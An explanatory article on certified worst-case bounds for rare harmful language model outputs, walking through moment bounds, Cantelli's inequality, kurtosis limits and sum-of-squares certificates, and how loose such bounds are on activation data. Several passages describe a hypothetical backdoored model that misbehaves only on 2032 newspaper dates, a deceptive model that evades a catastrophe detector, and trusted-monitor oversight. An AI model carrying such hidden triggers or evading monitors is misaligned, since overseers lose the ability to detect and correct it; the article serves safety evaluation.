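# Worst-case bounds on rare harmful model outputs from partial moment information

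## What does it mean to bound the probability of a rare harmful output?

A worst-case bound on a rare model output is a number proven to be at least as high as the probability that the model produces that output. Developers need such bounds because training lowers a model's average error over a very large set of examples, and a model that does well on average can still behave terribly on a few inputs that almost never occur. If those inputs are rare enough, no test of practical size will include one. Researchers try to bound the probability of these failures without finding them by using moments, which are averages of the numbers inside the model and of products of those numbers. The resulting moment bound is the highest failure probability compatible with those averages.

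The underlying problem has a precise statement. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start with a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x). They add an input distribution D, a fully specified recipe for drawing inputs at random, and a test C that returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) for any output. The quantity they want is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

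The target event is the output property that C tests for. Wu and Hilton call the task low probability estimation. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory.

The probability is calculated for inputs drawn from D, but real users may send inputs from a different distribution. If no input is more than k times as likely under that distribution as under D, then the target event is also at most k times as likely, so a bound of 10⁻⁹ under D becomes 10⁻⁶ for k = 1,000. This gives no useful bound for an attacker who finds one bad input and sends it repeatedly, because k is then too large.

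Testers may also deliberately choose a D that makes the event rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that checks the dates on the newspaper articles in its input and behaves well until the year is 2032. A tester who cannot forge a 2032 newspaper that passes this check could randomise details such as the president's name, in the hope that a tiny share of the draws will pass. The failure then has a small but non-zero probability under D, and the tester still has to detect that it is not zero.

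### The test for harm

C is hard to construct for real harms. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls it a catastrophe detector, where a catastrophe is behaviour that must never occur in the real world. The paper assumes such a detector can be built, because without a formal test there is no event whose probability could be computed. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system inspect what the stronger model proposes. The trusted system gets extra time, can query the stronger model and run experiments, and flags anything it cannot explain. Running this check on every output in deployment might be too expensive, so estimating the probability is still useful once a detector exists. The detector may also miss catastrophes. If it catches every kind at least one time in a hundred, the true catastrophe rate is at most a hundred times the rate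 at which it fires, so a bound on C still gives a weaker bound on catastrophes. If it never catches some kind, and the stronger model can predict this, even a valid bound on C is useless for that kind. False alarms cause a different problem. When harmless outputs trigger C more often than a deceptive model's mistakes do, the firing rate no longer distinguishes that model from a benign one.

Tests for less dramatic behaviour are easier to write down. Wu and Hilton suggest formalising "M writes buggy code" by giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in YES. This test defines bugs crudely, but it specifies a definite event.

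### Estimates, upper bounds and found examples

Suppose the true probability is 3 in 10 million and nobody knows it. An *estimate* is a best guess, which may be too low (10⁻⁸) or too high (10⁻⁵). Developers can use an estimate to compare two models or decide where to investigate further, to the extent that the method has done well on cases with known answers, but they cannot use it to rule anything out.

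If a proof gives a *certified upper bound* of 1 in 1,000, the probability of a harmful output is no higher than that, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. That is enough for a developer who can tolerate 1 in 100, but not for one who needs 1 in a billion. Every model has a valid upper bound of 1, so a loose bound is not evidence that a model is dangerous. It may reflect only how little information went into the proof.

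Finding an input that triggers the event gives a *lower bound*, because the event is at least as probable as that input is under D. The example proves that the failure can happen, which may be all a developer needs to know before fixing it, but the bound is usually too loose to be a useful estimate. An input of 30 tokens, each of which D picks with probability 1 in 1,000, has probability 10⁻⁹⁰, and the event could be far more probable than that. A search that finds no example leaves the lower bound at zero and does not change the upper bound.

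Researchers in this area mostly produce estimates, and the careful ones say so. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe their sampler as "not a formal safety-certification method". Computing the exact probability instead is not realistic. The Alignment Research Center points out that the general problem is at least NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases.

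### Random inputs and random outputs

Wu and Hilton's model always outputs its top-scoring token (greedy decoding, or "temperature 0"), so only the input is random. Deployed chatbots usually draw each token at random from a distribution, so the same question can get different answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment training as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution, where they are unlikely but still possible.

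In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that checking only a model's greedy answer can miss harmful outputs that appear under repeated sampling. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A classifier judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues list the fallibility of such judges as a limitation.

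Let p(x) be the probability that an output sampled for input x triggers the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. The overall probability is the average of p(x) over D. If one request in 10,000 has p(x) = 1% and the rest have zero, the overall probability is one in a million. Under greedy decoding p(x) can only be 0 or 1. The value of p(x) for one request is a poor guide to its value for similar requests. For the language model Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimated p(x) to be 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 0.19 for the worst of 25 rewordings.

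Hilton notes that one can treat the random bits used in sampling as part of the input, which makes the model deterministic. The definition above then also covers models that sample their outputs, but any averages used in a bound must also be taken over those bits.

### Why sampling runs out

The obvious method is to draw n inputs, run the model on each, and report the fraction that triggers the test. The relative error of this fraction is about 1/√(np) for a true probability p, so measuring a one-in-a-million event to within 10% takes around 100 million runs. When p is far below 1/n the fraction is almost always exactly zero, and a zero cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. (It does support a statistical limit of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, which is no help when the tolerable rate is much lower.)

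Such rates matter because models handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some days have two or three failures and others have none. Over a week, the chance rises to 99.9%.

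A service that handles a million queries is now small. TechRound reported in 2025 that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, a figure OpenAI confirmed. By July 2026, OpenAI claimed over a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The table compares that traffic with a test of 65,536 runs, assuming the same probability applies to both.

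| True probability | Chance that 65,536 runs include a failure | Average failures per day at 2.5 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 48% | 25,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.3% | 2,500 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.65% | 250 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.007% | 2.5 |

### The Wu and Hilton benchmark

To compare methods in this range, Wu and Hilton built a test bed small enough to find the true probabilities by brute force. It uses three transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and code. Their vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, which are words and word fragments. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long and come from eight distributions: hexadecimal strings, capitalised pieces of Python names, Python tokens ending in a colon, Python tokens starting with "if", capitals and punctuation after "He screamed" or "She screamed", English words, Spanish tokens, and a pattern-completion prompt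 of the form "A for … R for …". The target event is that one particular token gets the top score as the next token.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often each token was the model's top output. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens for the 2-layer model and 135 for the 4-layer one, so they used all of them. Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, the 65,536 in the table. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation from activations, and both beat plain sampling.

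They score an estimate q against the true p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, the Itakura–Saito loss. This loss is larger for underestimates. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, so they first pass each method's outputs through a curve fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment. That seems right, and it means the published losses make methods whose raw outputs are often zero look better than they are.

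The benchmark has other limits, most of which Wu and Hilton state themselves. Every token in an input is independent of the rest, so the "English" inputs are not coherent text. A single output token is also an odd stand-in for a catastrophe, because the worrying behaviours involve long outputs or actions in the world. If one specific token were the danger, a filter could block it, as the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges. The ground-truth probabilities are also estimated by sampling. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of hits is about four, which Parulekar and Liu convert into a relative standard error of 48%. They also caution that nobody has checked whether the results carry over from models of 1 to 4 layers to modern ones. All the methods that Wu and Hilton tested return estimates, so their ranking doesn't directly evaluate certified bounds,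 although the brute-force probabilities can still be used to measure how loose a bound is.

### From activations to a standardised distance

Moment bounds apply to numerical quantities, and the benchmark's models provide convenient ones. As a transformer processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. The model scores every token using the last list, which has 512 numbers in these models. Each token's score, called its *logit*, is a weighted sum of those numbers. For example, a toy model might have two activations, equal to 2 and −1, and three tokens. If the weights for "tree" are 1 and 3, its logit is 2 − 3 = −1. Weights of 4 and −1 give "the" a logit of 9, and weights of 2 and 1 give "cat" a logit of 3.

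The *logit margin* is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among all the other tokens. With "tree" as the target, the margin is −1 − 9 = −10. The target event occurs when the margin is positive, so bounding the event's probability means bounding the probability that the margin is positive.

Suppose the margin is −12 on half of the inputs and −8 on the other half. Its *mean* is −10, and its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, is 4. Its *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, is 2. The *standardised distance*, t, is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the event's threshold. Here the threshold is 0, so t = (0 − (−10))/2 = 5.

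*Covariance* measures whether two quantities move together; it is the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, equally often. If they always agree, their covariance is 1 and their sum has variance 4. If they are unrelated, their covariance is 0 and the sum has variance 2. If they always disagree, their covariance is −1 and the sum is always 0. A logit is a weighted sum of activations, so its spread depends on the covariance of every pair, and 512 activations form 130,816 pairs.

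*Kurtosis* is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It can distinguish rare large deviations from frequent small ones even when the variance is the same. The margin that alternates between −12 and −8 has kurtosis 16/16 = 1, the lowest possible value. If the margin is instead −10 on 30 inputs out of 32, −18 on one and −2 on one, the mean is still −10 and the variance still 4, but the kurtosis is 256/16 = 16. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) has kurtosis 3.

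If a margin with t = 5 were Gaussian, it would be positive with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 3.5 million inputs. The margin that alternates between −12 and −8 also has t = 5 but is never positive. A mean and variance that give t = 5 are compatible with both of these probabilities and with much larger ones.

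## How do a few moments limit the probability of an extreme value?

A mean and a variance limit the probability of extreme values because values far from the mean add to the variance. Suppose the logit margin has mean −10 and variance 4, and reaches 0 on a fraction p of inputs. On those inputs the margin is at least 10 above its mean, so they contribute at least 100p to the variance. Since the variance is 4, p is at most 4%. This is an instance of Chebyshev's inequality, which says that the probability of a value at least t standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/t².

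The limit of 1/25 is slightly higher than necessary. If some inputs have a margin of 0, the others must average slightly below −10 to keep the mean at −10, which also contributes to the variance. Counting this contribution lowers the limit to 1/26. The mean and variance alone can't give a lower limit, because a distribution with the same mean and variance reaches 1/26.

### The moment problem as a linear program

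Let X = (margin + 10)/2, the number of standard deviations by which the margin exceeds its mean. X has mean 0 and variance 1, and a margin of 0 corresponds to X = 5. The target event requires a positive margin, so X > 5. The bounds below are for X ≥ t, which includes exact ties and is therefore at least as probable as X > t.

The moment problem asks for the highest possible P(X ≥ t) among all distributions with the known moments. Suppose for now that X can only take the values −100, −99.9, −99.8 and so on up to 100. A distribution is then a list of 2,001 probabilities pᵢ, one for each value xᵢ, and the problem is to

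maximise the sum of pᵢ over all xᵢ ≥ 5,

subject to Σpᵢ = 1, Σpᵢxᵢ = 0, Σpᵢxᵢ² = 1 and every pᵢ ≥ 0.

The squares apply only to the xᵢ, which are fixed numbers. The problem is linear in the unknown pᵢ, so it is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. Here the solution puts probability 1/26 on X = 5 and 25/26 on X = −0.2. Removing the grid turns the sums into expectations and allows any distribution on the real line. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, write the problem in this form for any number of moments and variables.

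The solution has so few points because a linear program with three equations has an optimal solution in which at most three unknowns are non-zero. More generally, *Bounding probability of small deviation on sum of independent random variables* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2020) points out that when k moments are known, counting the total probability of 1 as a moment, it is enough to consider distributions on at most k points. The extremal distribution, the one that attains the worst case, therefore usually puts all its probability on a few points, unlike a bell curve.

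However, the grid program does not prove an upper bound, because a proof has to cover every distribution and the program only finds the worst one on the grid. A distribution off the grid might be worse. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves such programs with 10,000 to 20,000 points, but only to check answers that it proves in another way.

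Pafnuty Chebyshev posed the problem in 1874 without a proof. His student Andrey Markov solved it ten years later in his doctoral thesis, using continued fractions. The modern proof is easier and uses a polynomial.

### Replacing the search with a polynomial

Choose a polynomial q(x) = λ₀ + λ₁x + λ₂x² with two properties:

- q(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x;
- q(x) ≥ 1 for every x ≥ t.

Think of q(x) as a penalty that depends on an input's value of X. No penalty is negative, and every input in the event has a penalty of at least 1. The average penalty is therefore at least as large as the fraction of inputs in the event:

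P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[q(X)] = λ₀ + λ₁E[X] + λ₂E[X²] = λ₀ + λ₂.

The last step uses only the mean of 0 and the variance of 1, so a single polynomial bounds the probability for every distribution with those two moments.

Finding the polynomial with the lowest average penalty is the *dual* of the original linear program. The original has three equations and one unknown for each possible value of X, while the dual has three unknowns, one for each equation, and an inequality for each possible value of X. Stopping a search over distributions early may give a worst case that is too low, but stopping a search over polynomials early still gives a valid bound, though a looser one than necessary.

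The polynomial q can contain only powers of x whose moments are known, which explains why some moments are more useful than others. With only the mean, q must be a straight line. A line that never goes below zero is flat, and its height must be at least 1, so the bound is 1. The variance allows a parabola. Adding only the third moment doesn't help, because a cubic always goes below zero on one side. The next improvement comes from the fourth moment. Often we know only that E[X⁴] ≤ κ, where κ is an upper limit on the kurtosis. The coefficient λ₄ must then be at least 0, so that replacing E[X⁴] with κ cannot lower the bound.

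In 1960 Keiiti Isii and Samuel Karlin independently showed that, for certain inequalities of this type, the bound from the best polynomial equals the true worst case. Bertsimas and Popescu show more generally that the two are equal if some distribution would still match the moments after any sufficiently small change to them. A kurtosis of exactly 1 does not meet this condition, but only one standardised distribution has that kurtosis. It takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, so its tail probabilities can be calculated directly.

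### Cantelli's inequality from start to finish

For a mean and a variance the best polynomial is a parabola that anyone can find by hand. Take

q(x) = (x + c)²/(t + c)², with c > 0.

This is a square, so it is never negative. It equals 1 at x = t and keeps rising to the right, so it is at least 1 on the whole event. Expanding the square and using E[X] = 0 and E[X²] = 1 gives

E[q(X)] = (1 + c²)/(t + c)².

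Every positive c gives a valid bound. A huge c gives a bound of about 1, and a c close to 0 gives Chebyshev's 1/t². The derivative with respect to c is zero when c(t + c) = 1 + c², which simplifies to c = 1/t. Substituting this value gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(X ≥ t) ≤ (1 + 1/t²)/(t + 1/t)² = 1/(1 + t²).

For t = 5 the polynomial is (5x + 1)²/676 and the bound is 26/676 = 1/26, or about 3.8%.

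So far this shows only that 1/26 is the best bound from one family of parabolas. To show that no other method can do better, it is enough to find a distribution that reaches it. The polynomial indicates where to look. The average penalty equals the probability of the event only if there is no wasted penalty anywhere: each value of X that occurs must have a penalty of exactly 1 if it is in the event and exactly 0 if it is not. The parabola is 0 only at x = −1/t, and within the event it is 1 only at x = t. The distribution must therefore consist of those two points, and a mean of 0 fixes their probabilities:

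- X = t with probability 1/(1 + t²);
- X = −1/t with probability t²/(1 + t²).

The variance is t²/(1 + t²) + 1/(1 + t²) = 1, as required. Li and colleagues prove that this is the only distribution that attains the bound. In the running example, the margin is 0 on one input in 26 and −10.4 on the rest.

The table gives the average of (5X + 1)²/676 for three margins, all with mean −10 and variance 4.

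| Margin | Average penalty | P(margin ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −12 or −8, equally often | 1/26 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 1/26 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 on one input in 26, otherwise −10.4 | 1/26 | 1/26 |

The average penalty is identical in every row because it depends only on the mean and variance.

The target event requires a strictly positive margin, but the higher of the two points in the worst-case distribution is exactly 0, so the event does not happen under that distribution. Moving that point slightly above 0 and adjusting the other one can bring the event's probability arbitrarily close to 1/26. The bound is therefore still the best possible, although no distribution attains it.

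Francesco Paolo Cantelli published the inequality in 1928, but it goes back to Chebyshev's work of 1874. Bertsimas and Popescu traced it only as far back as an exercise in a 1937 book by James Uspensky and complained that recent textbooks had "strangely ignored" it.

### From polynomials to semidefinite programs

With a fourth moment, q can include x⁴, and it is no longer obvious whether q is ever negative. Checking every real number is impossible, but writing q as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative.

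In one variable, this restriction costs nothing, because every non-negative polynomial is a sum of two squares. David Hilbert established this in 1888, and the proof that Guo and colleagues give is short. Factor the polynomial. Each real root must appear an even number of times, since otherwise the polynomial would change sign there, so the real roots contribute squares. The complex roots come in pairs a ± bi, and each pair contributes a factor (x − a)² + b², which is a sum of two squares. Multiplying such factors together always gives another sum of two squares, because

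(A² + B²)(C² + D²) = (AC + BD)² + (AD − BC)².

A solver can search for sums of squares by searching for a matrix. Let z be the column (1, x, x²) and let G be a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix. Then zᵀGz is a polynomial of degree four:

G₀₀ + 2G₀₁x + (2G₀₂ + G₁₁)x² + 2G₁₂x³ + G₂₂x⁴.

If G has no negative eigenvalues, it is called *positive semidefinite* and can be factored as LLᵀ, so zᵀGz is the sum of the squares of the entries of Lᵀz. Conversely, any sum of squares gives a matrix of this kind. Checking that q is never negative therefore becomes checking whether there is a positive semidefinite G for which zᵀGz has the same coefficients as q.

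Take 144x⁴ − 264x² + 121. One matrix with these coefficients is

```
 121     0   −132
   0     0      0
−132     0    144
```

since 2 × (−132) + 0 = −264. It is positive semidefinite, and it corresponds to the single square (12x² − 11)². Changing −132 to −100 and the middle entry to −64 gives the same polynomial, but that matrix has a negative eigenvalue and proves nothing. The solver's job is to find a matrix that works.

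The requirement that q be at least 1 on the event concerns only x ≥ t, so it needs a slightly different form. One writes

q(x) − 1 = s(x) + (x − t)r(x),

where s and r are both sums of squares. For x ≥ t every part of the right-hand side is non-negative. In one variable this form also costs nothing. Bertsimas and Popescu reach the same conclusion by substituting x = t(1 + u²) for positive t. As u runs over all real numbers, x runs over exactly the values from t upwards, so a condition on the half-line becomes a condition on the whole line.

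Together, these pieces form a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknowns include matrices that must be positive semidefinite. For a limit κ on the kurtosis, the program minimises λ₀ + λ₂ + λ₄κ. Its unknowns are the four coefficients of q (there is no x³ term if the third moment is unknown), a 3 × 3 matrix each for q and s, and a 2 × 2 matrix for r. Linear equations force the coefficients to match. Li and colleagues' solver typically solved each such problem in less than a tenth of a second.

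Bertsimas and Popescu showed that a single semidefinite program gives the best bound for any number of moments of one variable. *A Conic Programming Approach to Generalized Tchebycheff Inequalities* (2005) extended the approach from probabilities to the expected values of piecewise polynomial functions. *Dual certificates and efficient rational sum-of-squares decompositions for polynomial optimization* (2021) traces the general technique of finding sums of squares by semidefinite programming to Yurii Nesterov, Pablo Parrilo and Jean Lasserre.

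In one dimension, the method is exact because the best polynomial gives a bound equal to the probability under the worst distribution, and every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares. Most non-negative polynomials in several variables are not sums of squares, which complicates bounds that use a whole activation vector. The bound is exact only for the moments supplied, so the true probability may be far lower.

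### The matrix of moments

A second small matrix determines whether a set of moments is possible at all. For four moments m₁ to m₄, where mⱼ = E[Xʲ], it is

```
1    m₁   m₂
m₁   m₂   m₃
m₂   m₃   m₄
```

This matrix is the average of zzᵀ, with z = (1, X, X²) as before. For any fixed vector v, multiplying the matrix by v on both sides gives the average of (v·z)², which cannot be negative, so the matrix must be positive semidefinite. Bertsimas, Popescu and Sethuraman use this argument in *Moment Problems and Semidefinite Optimization* and also state the converse, that if the matrix is positive semidefinite, some distribution has those moments.

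With mean 0 and variance 1, the condition reduces to

kurtosis ≥ 1 + m₃².

A standardised margin cannot have both a kurtosis of 2 and a third moment of 1.5, because its kurtosis must be at least 1 plus the square of its third moment, which here is 3.25. If someone reports both values, at least one is wrong. This check is quick and worth running before computing any bound, although moments that pass it can still be wrong.

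Multiplying G and the moment matrix entry by entry and adding up the results gives the bound, E[q(X)]. Each additional moment adds entries to G that the solver can choose, as long as G remains positive semidefinite and the condition on the event holds. Setting the new entries to zero gives the previous bound, so extra moments never make the best bound worse.

### What makes a bound certified

Suppose the margin with t = 5 also has a kurtosis of at most 3, the Gaussian value. Li and colleagues' general solution then gives the polynomial

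q(x) = (12x² − 11)²/83,521.

It is a square, so it is never negative. On the event, one can factor

q(x) − 1 = 24(x − 5)(x + 5)(6x² + 139)/83,521,

and for x ≥ 5 every factor is non-negative. The average penalty is at most (144 × 3 − 264 + 121)/83,521 = 289/83,521 = 1/289. That completes the proof. A reader can check it with a pencil and does not need to know how anyone found the polynomial. (The worst case is again a few spikes. The margin is 0 on one input in 289, about −8.09 on 48.9% of inputs and about −11.91 on 50.7%.)

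A solver returns decimals accurate to about ten digits, which are not exact enough for a proof like this. The coefficients might fail to match in the eleventh digit, or a matrix might have an eigenvalue of −10⁻¹², and then the inequality is not strictly true. A *certified* bound comes with a polynomial and matrices made of exact numbers, such as fractions, so a separate program can verify every step without trusting the solver.

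The main check is ordinary elimination on each matrix. For the matrix with entries 121, −132 and 144, the first pivot is 121. The second is 0, which is allowed because the rest of its row is also 0. The third is 144 − 132²/121 = 0. No pivot is negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite, but the last pivot leaves no margin for rounding error. If rounding changes 144 to 143.999, that pivot becomes −0.001 and the polynomial dips below zero.

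This fragility is normal for the best possible bounds. The polynomial has to touch zero at the points of the extremal distribution outside the event, which forces the matrix to have a zero eigenvalue that careless rounding easily makes negative. Li and colleagues first round the solver's output to fractions, adjust the fractions until the coefficients match exactly, and test the matrices. If that fails, they rerun the solver with a bound that is worse by 10⁻⁹ or, failing that, 10⁻⁶, which leaves room for rounding. Such a change is negligible next to 1/289, but it would ruin a bound meant to show that a failure has probability below 10⁻⁹.

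Their checker is a separate program of about 370 lines that rejects any file containing a decimal approximation. It recomputes the polynomial and the bound and tests every matrix. It also rejected all eight kinds of deliberately corrupted certificates they gave it. AI agents proposed many of the formulas and polynomials, but this does not weaken the proofs, because only the checker could mark a result as certified.

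It certified 47 of the 48 combinations of threshold and kurtosis tried. In the remaining case, with t = 1/2 and a kurtosis of at most 3/2, the software wrongly converted a decimal into a complicated algebraic number, and the checker found that the two sides of an equation no longer matched. That bound is therefore uncertified, though its numerical value was almost certainly right, since it agreed with the independent grid program to within 3 × 10⁻⁸.

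Using the checker still requires trusting SymPy, a mathematics library it shares with the software that produces the certificates, because a bug there could affect both. To address this, Li and colleagues test each matrix in two ways. The checker accepts a matrix that passes either test, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring both, but in practice the matrices passed both.

Two other papers follow a similar procedure. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) recovers exact fractions from numerical solutions, checks them by elimination and translates the results into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) does the rounding for a polynomial in eight variables and publishes the matrices and a script for checking them.

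These checks prove that *if* the margin has mean −10, variance 4 and kurtosis at most 3, its probability of reaching 0 is at most 1/289. They do not test whether the margin has those moments. If the kurtosis turns out to be as high as 4, the same polynomial gives a new bound without rerunning the solver, because it is still at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on the event. Its average is then at most 433/83,521, so the probability of reaching 0 is at most about 1 in 193.

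## How loose is the best possible bound on a single logit margin?

For a margin whose mean lies five standard deviations below the threshold, the best bound from the mean and variance is 1/26, or 3.8%. If the margin is Gaussian, it is positive on only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ of inputs, so the bound is about 134,000 times too high. Knowing that the kurtosis is at most 3 lowers the bound to 1/289, or 0.35%, which is still 12,000 times too high.

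A better solver could not lower either number, because some distribution with the stated moments reaches each of them. The bounds are loose because the moments constrain the distribution so little. How loose they are also depends on the unknown true distribution. Suppose the margin follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian and a kurtosis of 9. The probability that it lands at least five standard deviations above its mean is then 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. The best bound for a kurtosis of 9 is 1.4%, about 20 times too high, while the Gaussian figure is 2,300 times too low.

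The common complaint that such bounds have unrealistic worst cases has less force for hidden failures. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, repeat the criticism that only "pathological distributions" attain Chebyshev's inequality, but they work on problems such as stock ordering, where nobody expects demand to take just two values. A model that behaves much the same on 288 inputs and fails on the 289th reasonably represents one with a hidden trigger, although a real trigger would probably be far rarer.

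### When a kurtosis limit helps

Li and colleagues worked out the best bound for every threshold t and every upper limit κ on the kurtosis. For rare events it is usually

P(X ≥ t) ≤ (κ − 1)/((t² − 1)² + κ − 1).

This bound comes from applying Cantelli's inequality to X² instead of X. The average of X² is 1 and its variance is at most κ − 1. When X is at least 5, X² is at least 25, which is 24 above its average. Cantelli's inequality therefore bounds the probability that X is at least 5 by (κ − 1)/(24² + κ − 1). For κ = 3, this is 2/578, or 1/289.

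Squaring removes the sign, so the same number also bounds the chance that the margin lies at least five standard deviations from its mean in *either* direction. Li and colleagues prove that a bound on the upper side alone cannot be lower, as long as t is large enough for the formula to apply.

The formula stops being the best bound when κ is too large. Cantelli's worst case, with X = 5 on one input in 26 and X = −0.2 on the rest, has a kurtosis of 24.04. If the known limit on the kurtosis is 24.04 or more, it does not exclude this distribution, and the bound stays at 1/26. In general, a kurtosis limit adds nothing when

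κ ≥ t² − 1 + 1/t².

For a fixed κ, this happens for thresholds between 1/c and c, where c = (√(κ + 3) + √(κ − 1))/2. With κ = 3, the range is 0.52 to 1.93 standard deviations. The formula applies above this range, and Li and colleagues find two more regimes below it. In one, which exists only for κ up to 3/2, the worst-case probability does not change with the threshold. In the other, the worst-case probability comes from solving a system of equations, and they prove that no formula built from square roots can express it. Both regimes concern thresholds less than one standard deviation above the mean, so they do not matter for rare events.

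| Upper limit on kurtosis | Best bound at t = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35% |
| 4 | 0.52% |
| 6 | 0.86% |
| 9 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 2.5% |
| 24.04 or more | 3.8% |

The bound at t = 5 would fall to one in a million only if the kurtosis were below 1.0006, almost the lowest possible value. Knowing the third moment as well tightens the bound only slightly. If the third moment is zero, as it is for any symmetric distribution, a 1954 result by Marvin Zelen lowers the bound for κ = 3 from 1/289 to 1/314.

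### How heavy are the tails of real activations?

The relevant kurtosis here is that of the margin across inputs. Much of the published work on "outliers" in language models measures other quantities. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes kurtosis across the channels of a single token, which shows whether a few activations are much larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that some dimensions near the end of GPT-2 reach magnitudes of 3,000. An activation that stays close to 3,000 on every input hardly varies, so it may contribute nothing to the tail of the margin. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) finds that logits fit a Student-t distribution better than a Gaussian. This hints that the margin may also have heavy tails, but logits pooled across the vocabulary can have heavy tails even if each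 token's logit is Gaussian across inputs.

The most useful measurements come from Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, which covers 454 model-layer pairs from language, vision, protein and genomic models. In most pairs, the kurtosis of an activation across tokens was below about 3.3. A kurtosis of 3.3 would put the bound at t = 5 at 0.40%, close to the bound for a Gaussian.

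Some layers had heavier tails, such as layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, where the kurtosis was 4.11. Simon and colleagues projected that layer's activations onto 5,000 random directions and recorded the largest of 100,000 values in each. The typical maximum was 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for Gaussian data. A Gaussian variable exceeds 8 standard deviations with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a Gaussian fit to this layer would underestimate the observed rate of roughly one in 100,000 by about ten orders of magnitude. The kurtosis bound at that distance is 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, perhaps 80 times the observed rate. Such extreme values are hard to detect from the kurtosis, because a single value of 8 among 100,000 adds only 8⁴/100,000 = 0.04 to it.

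Kurtosis also varies with direction in activation space. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, ran 5,000 photographs through six image encoders. Along each encoder's own coordinates, the average kurtosis was within 0.04 of the Gaussian value of 3. They then whitened the activations, changing coordinates so that the activations were uncorrelated and all had variance 1. Along the new axes, the average kurtosis was between 3.5 and 4.5. A logit margin depends on particular directions in activation space, so a near-Gaussian average over the original coordinates is little evidence that the margin itself is near-Gaussian.

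Their explanation is that whitening magnifies directions in which the encoder varies little, and that the spread along those directions varies between inputs. Mixing narrow and wide Gaussians produces heavy tails. Suppose the distribution is Gaussian with variance 0.5 on half the inputs and 1.5 on the other half. The overall variance is 1 and the kurtosis is only 3.75, but the probability of exceeding 5 standard deviations is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 39 times the Gaussian value.

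The evidence for the benchmark's own models is indirect. Parulekar and Liu built a sampler that assumes a distribution for the final-layer activations. Switching from a Student-t to a Gaussian raised its loss by a median factor of about five. They also tested 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal inputs with the 2-layer model and counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The share was 92% with a Gaussian. With a Student-t, it was 50% at ten degrees of freedom (kurtosis 4), 8% at five (kurtosis 9), and zero at three (infinite kurtosis). The choice of distribution made little difference on English words and on Python tokens ending in a colon.

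Parulekar and Liu chose these settings because the estimates improved, so the settings are not measurements of kurtosis. Their printed formula also gives each Student-t distribution a scale of 1. With five degrees of freedom, that makes its variance 5/3, whereas whitened activations have variance 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a wider distribution rather than heavier tails.

Large language models may be worse. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures the kurtosis of individual channels in several architectures and finds persistently high values throughout models with standard softmax attention. Average kurtosis was two to three times lower in models with linear attention.

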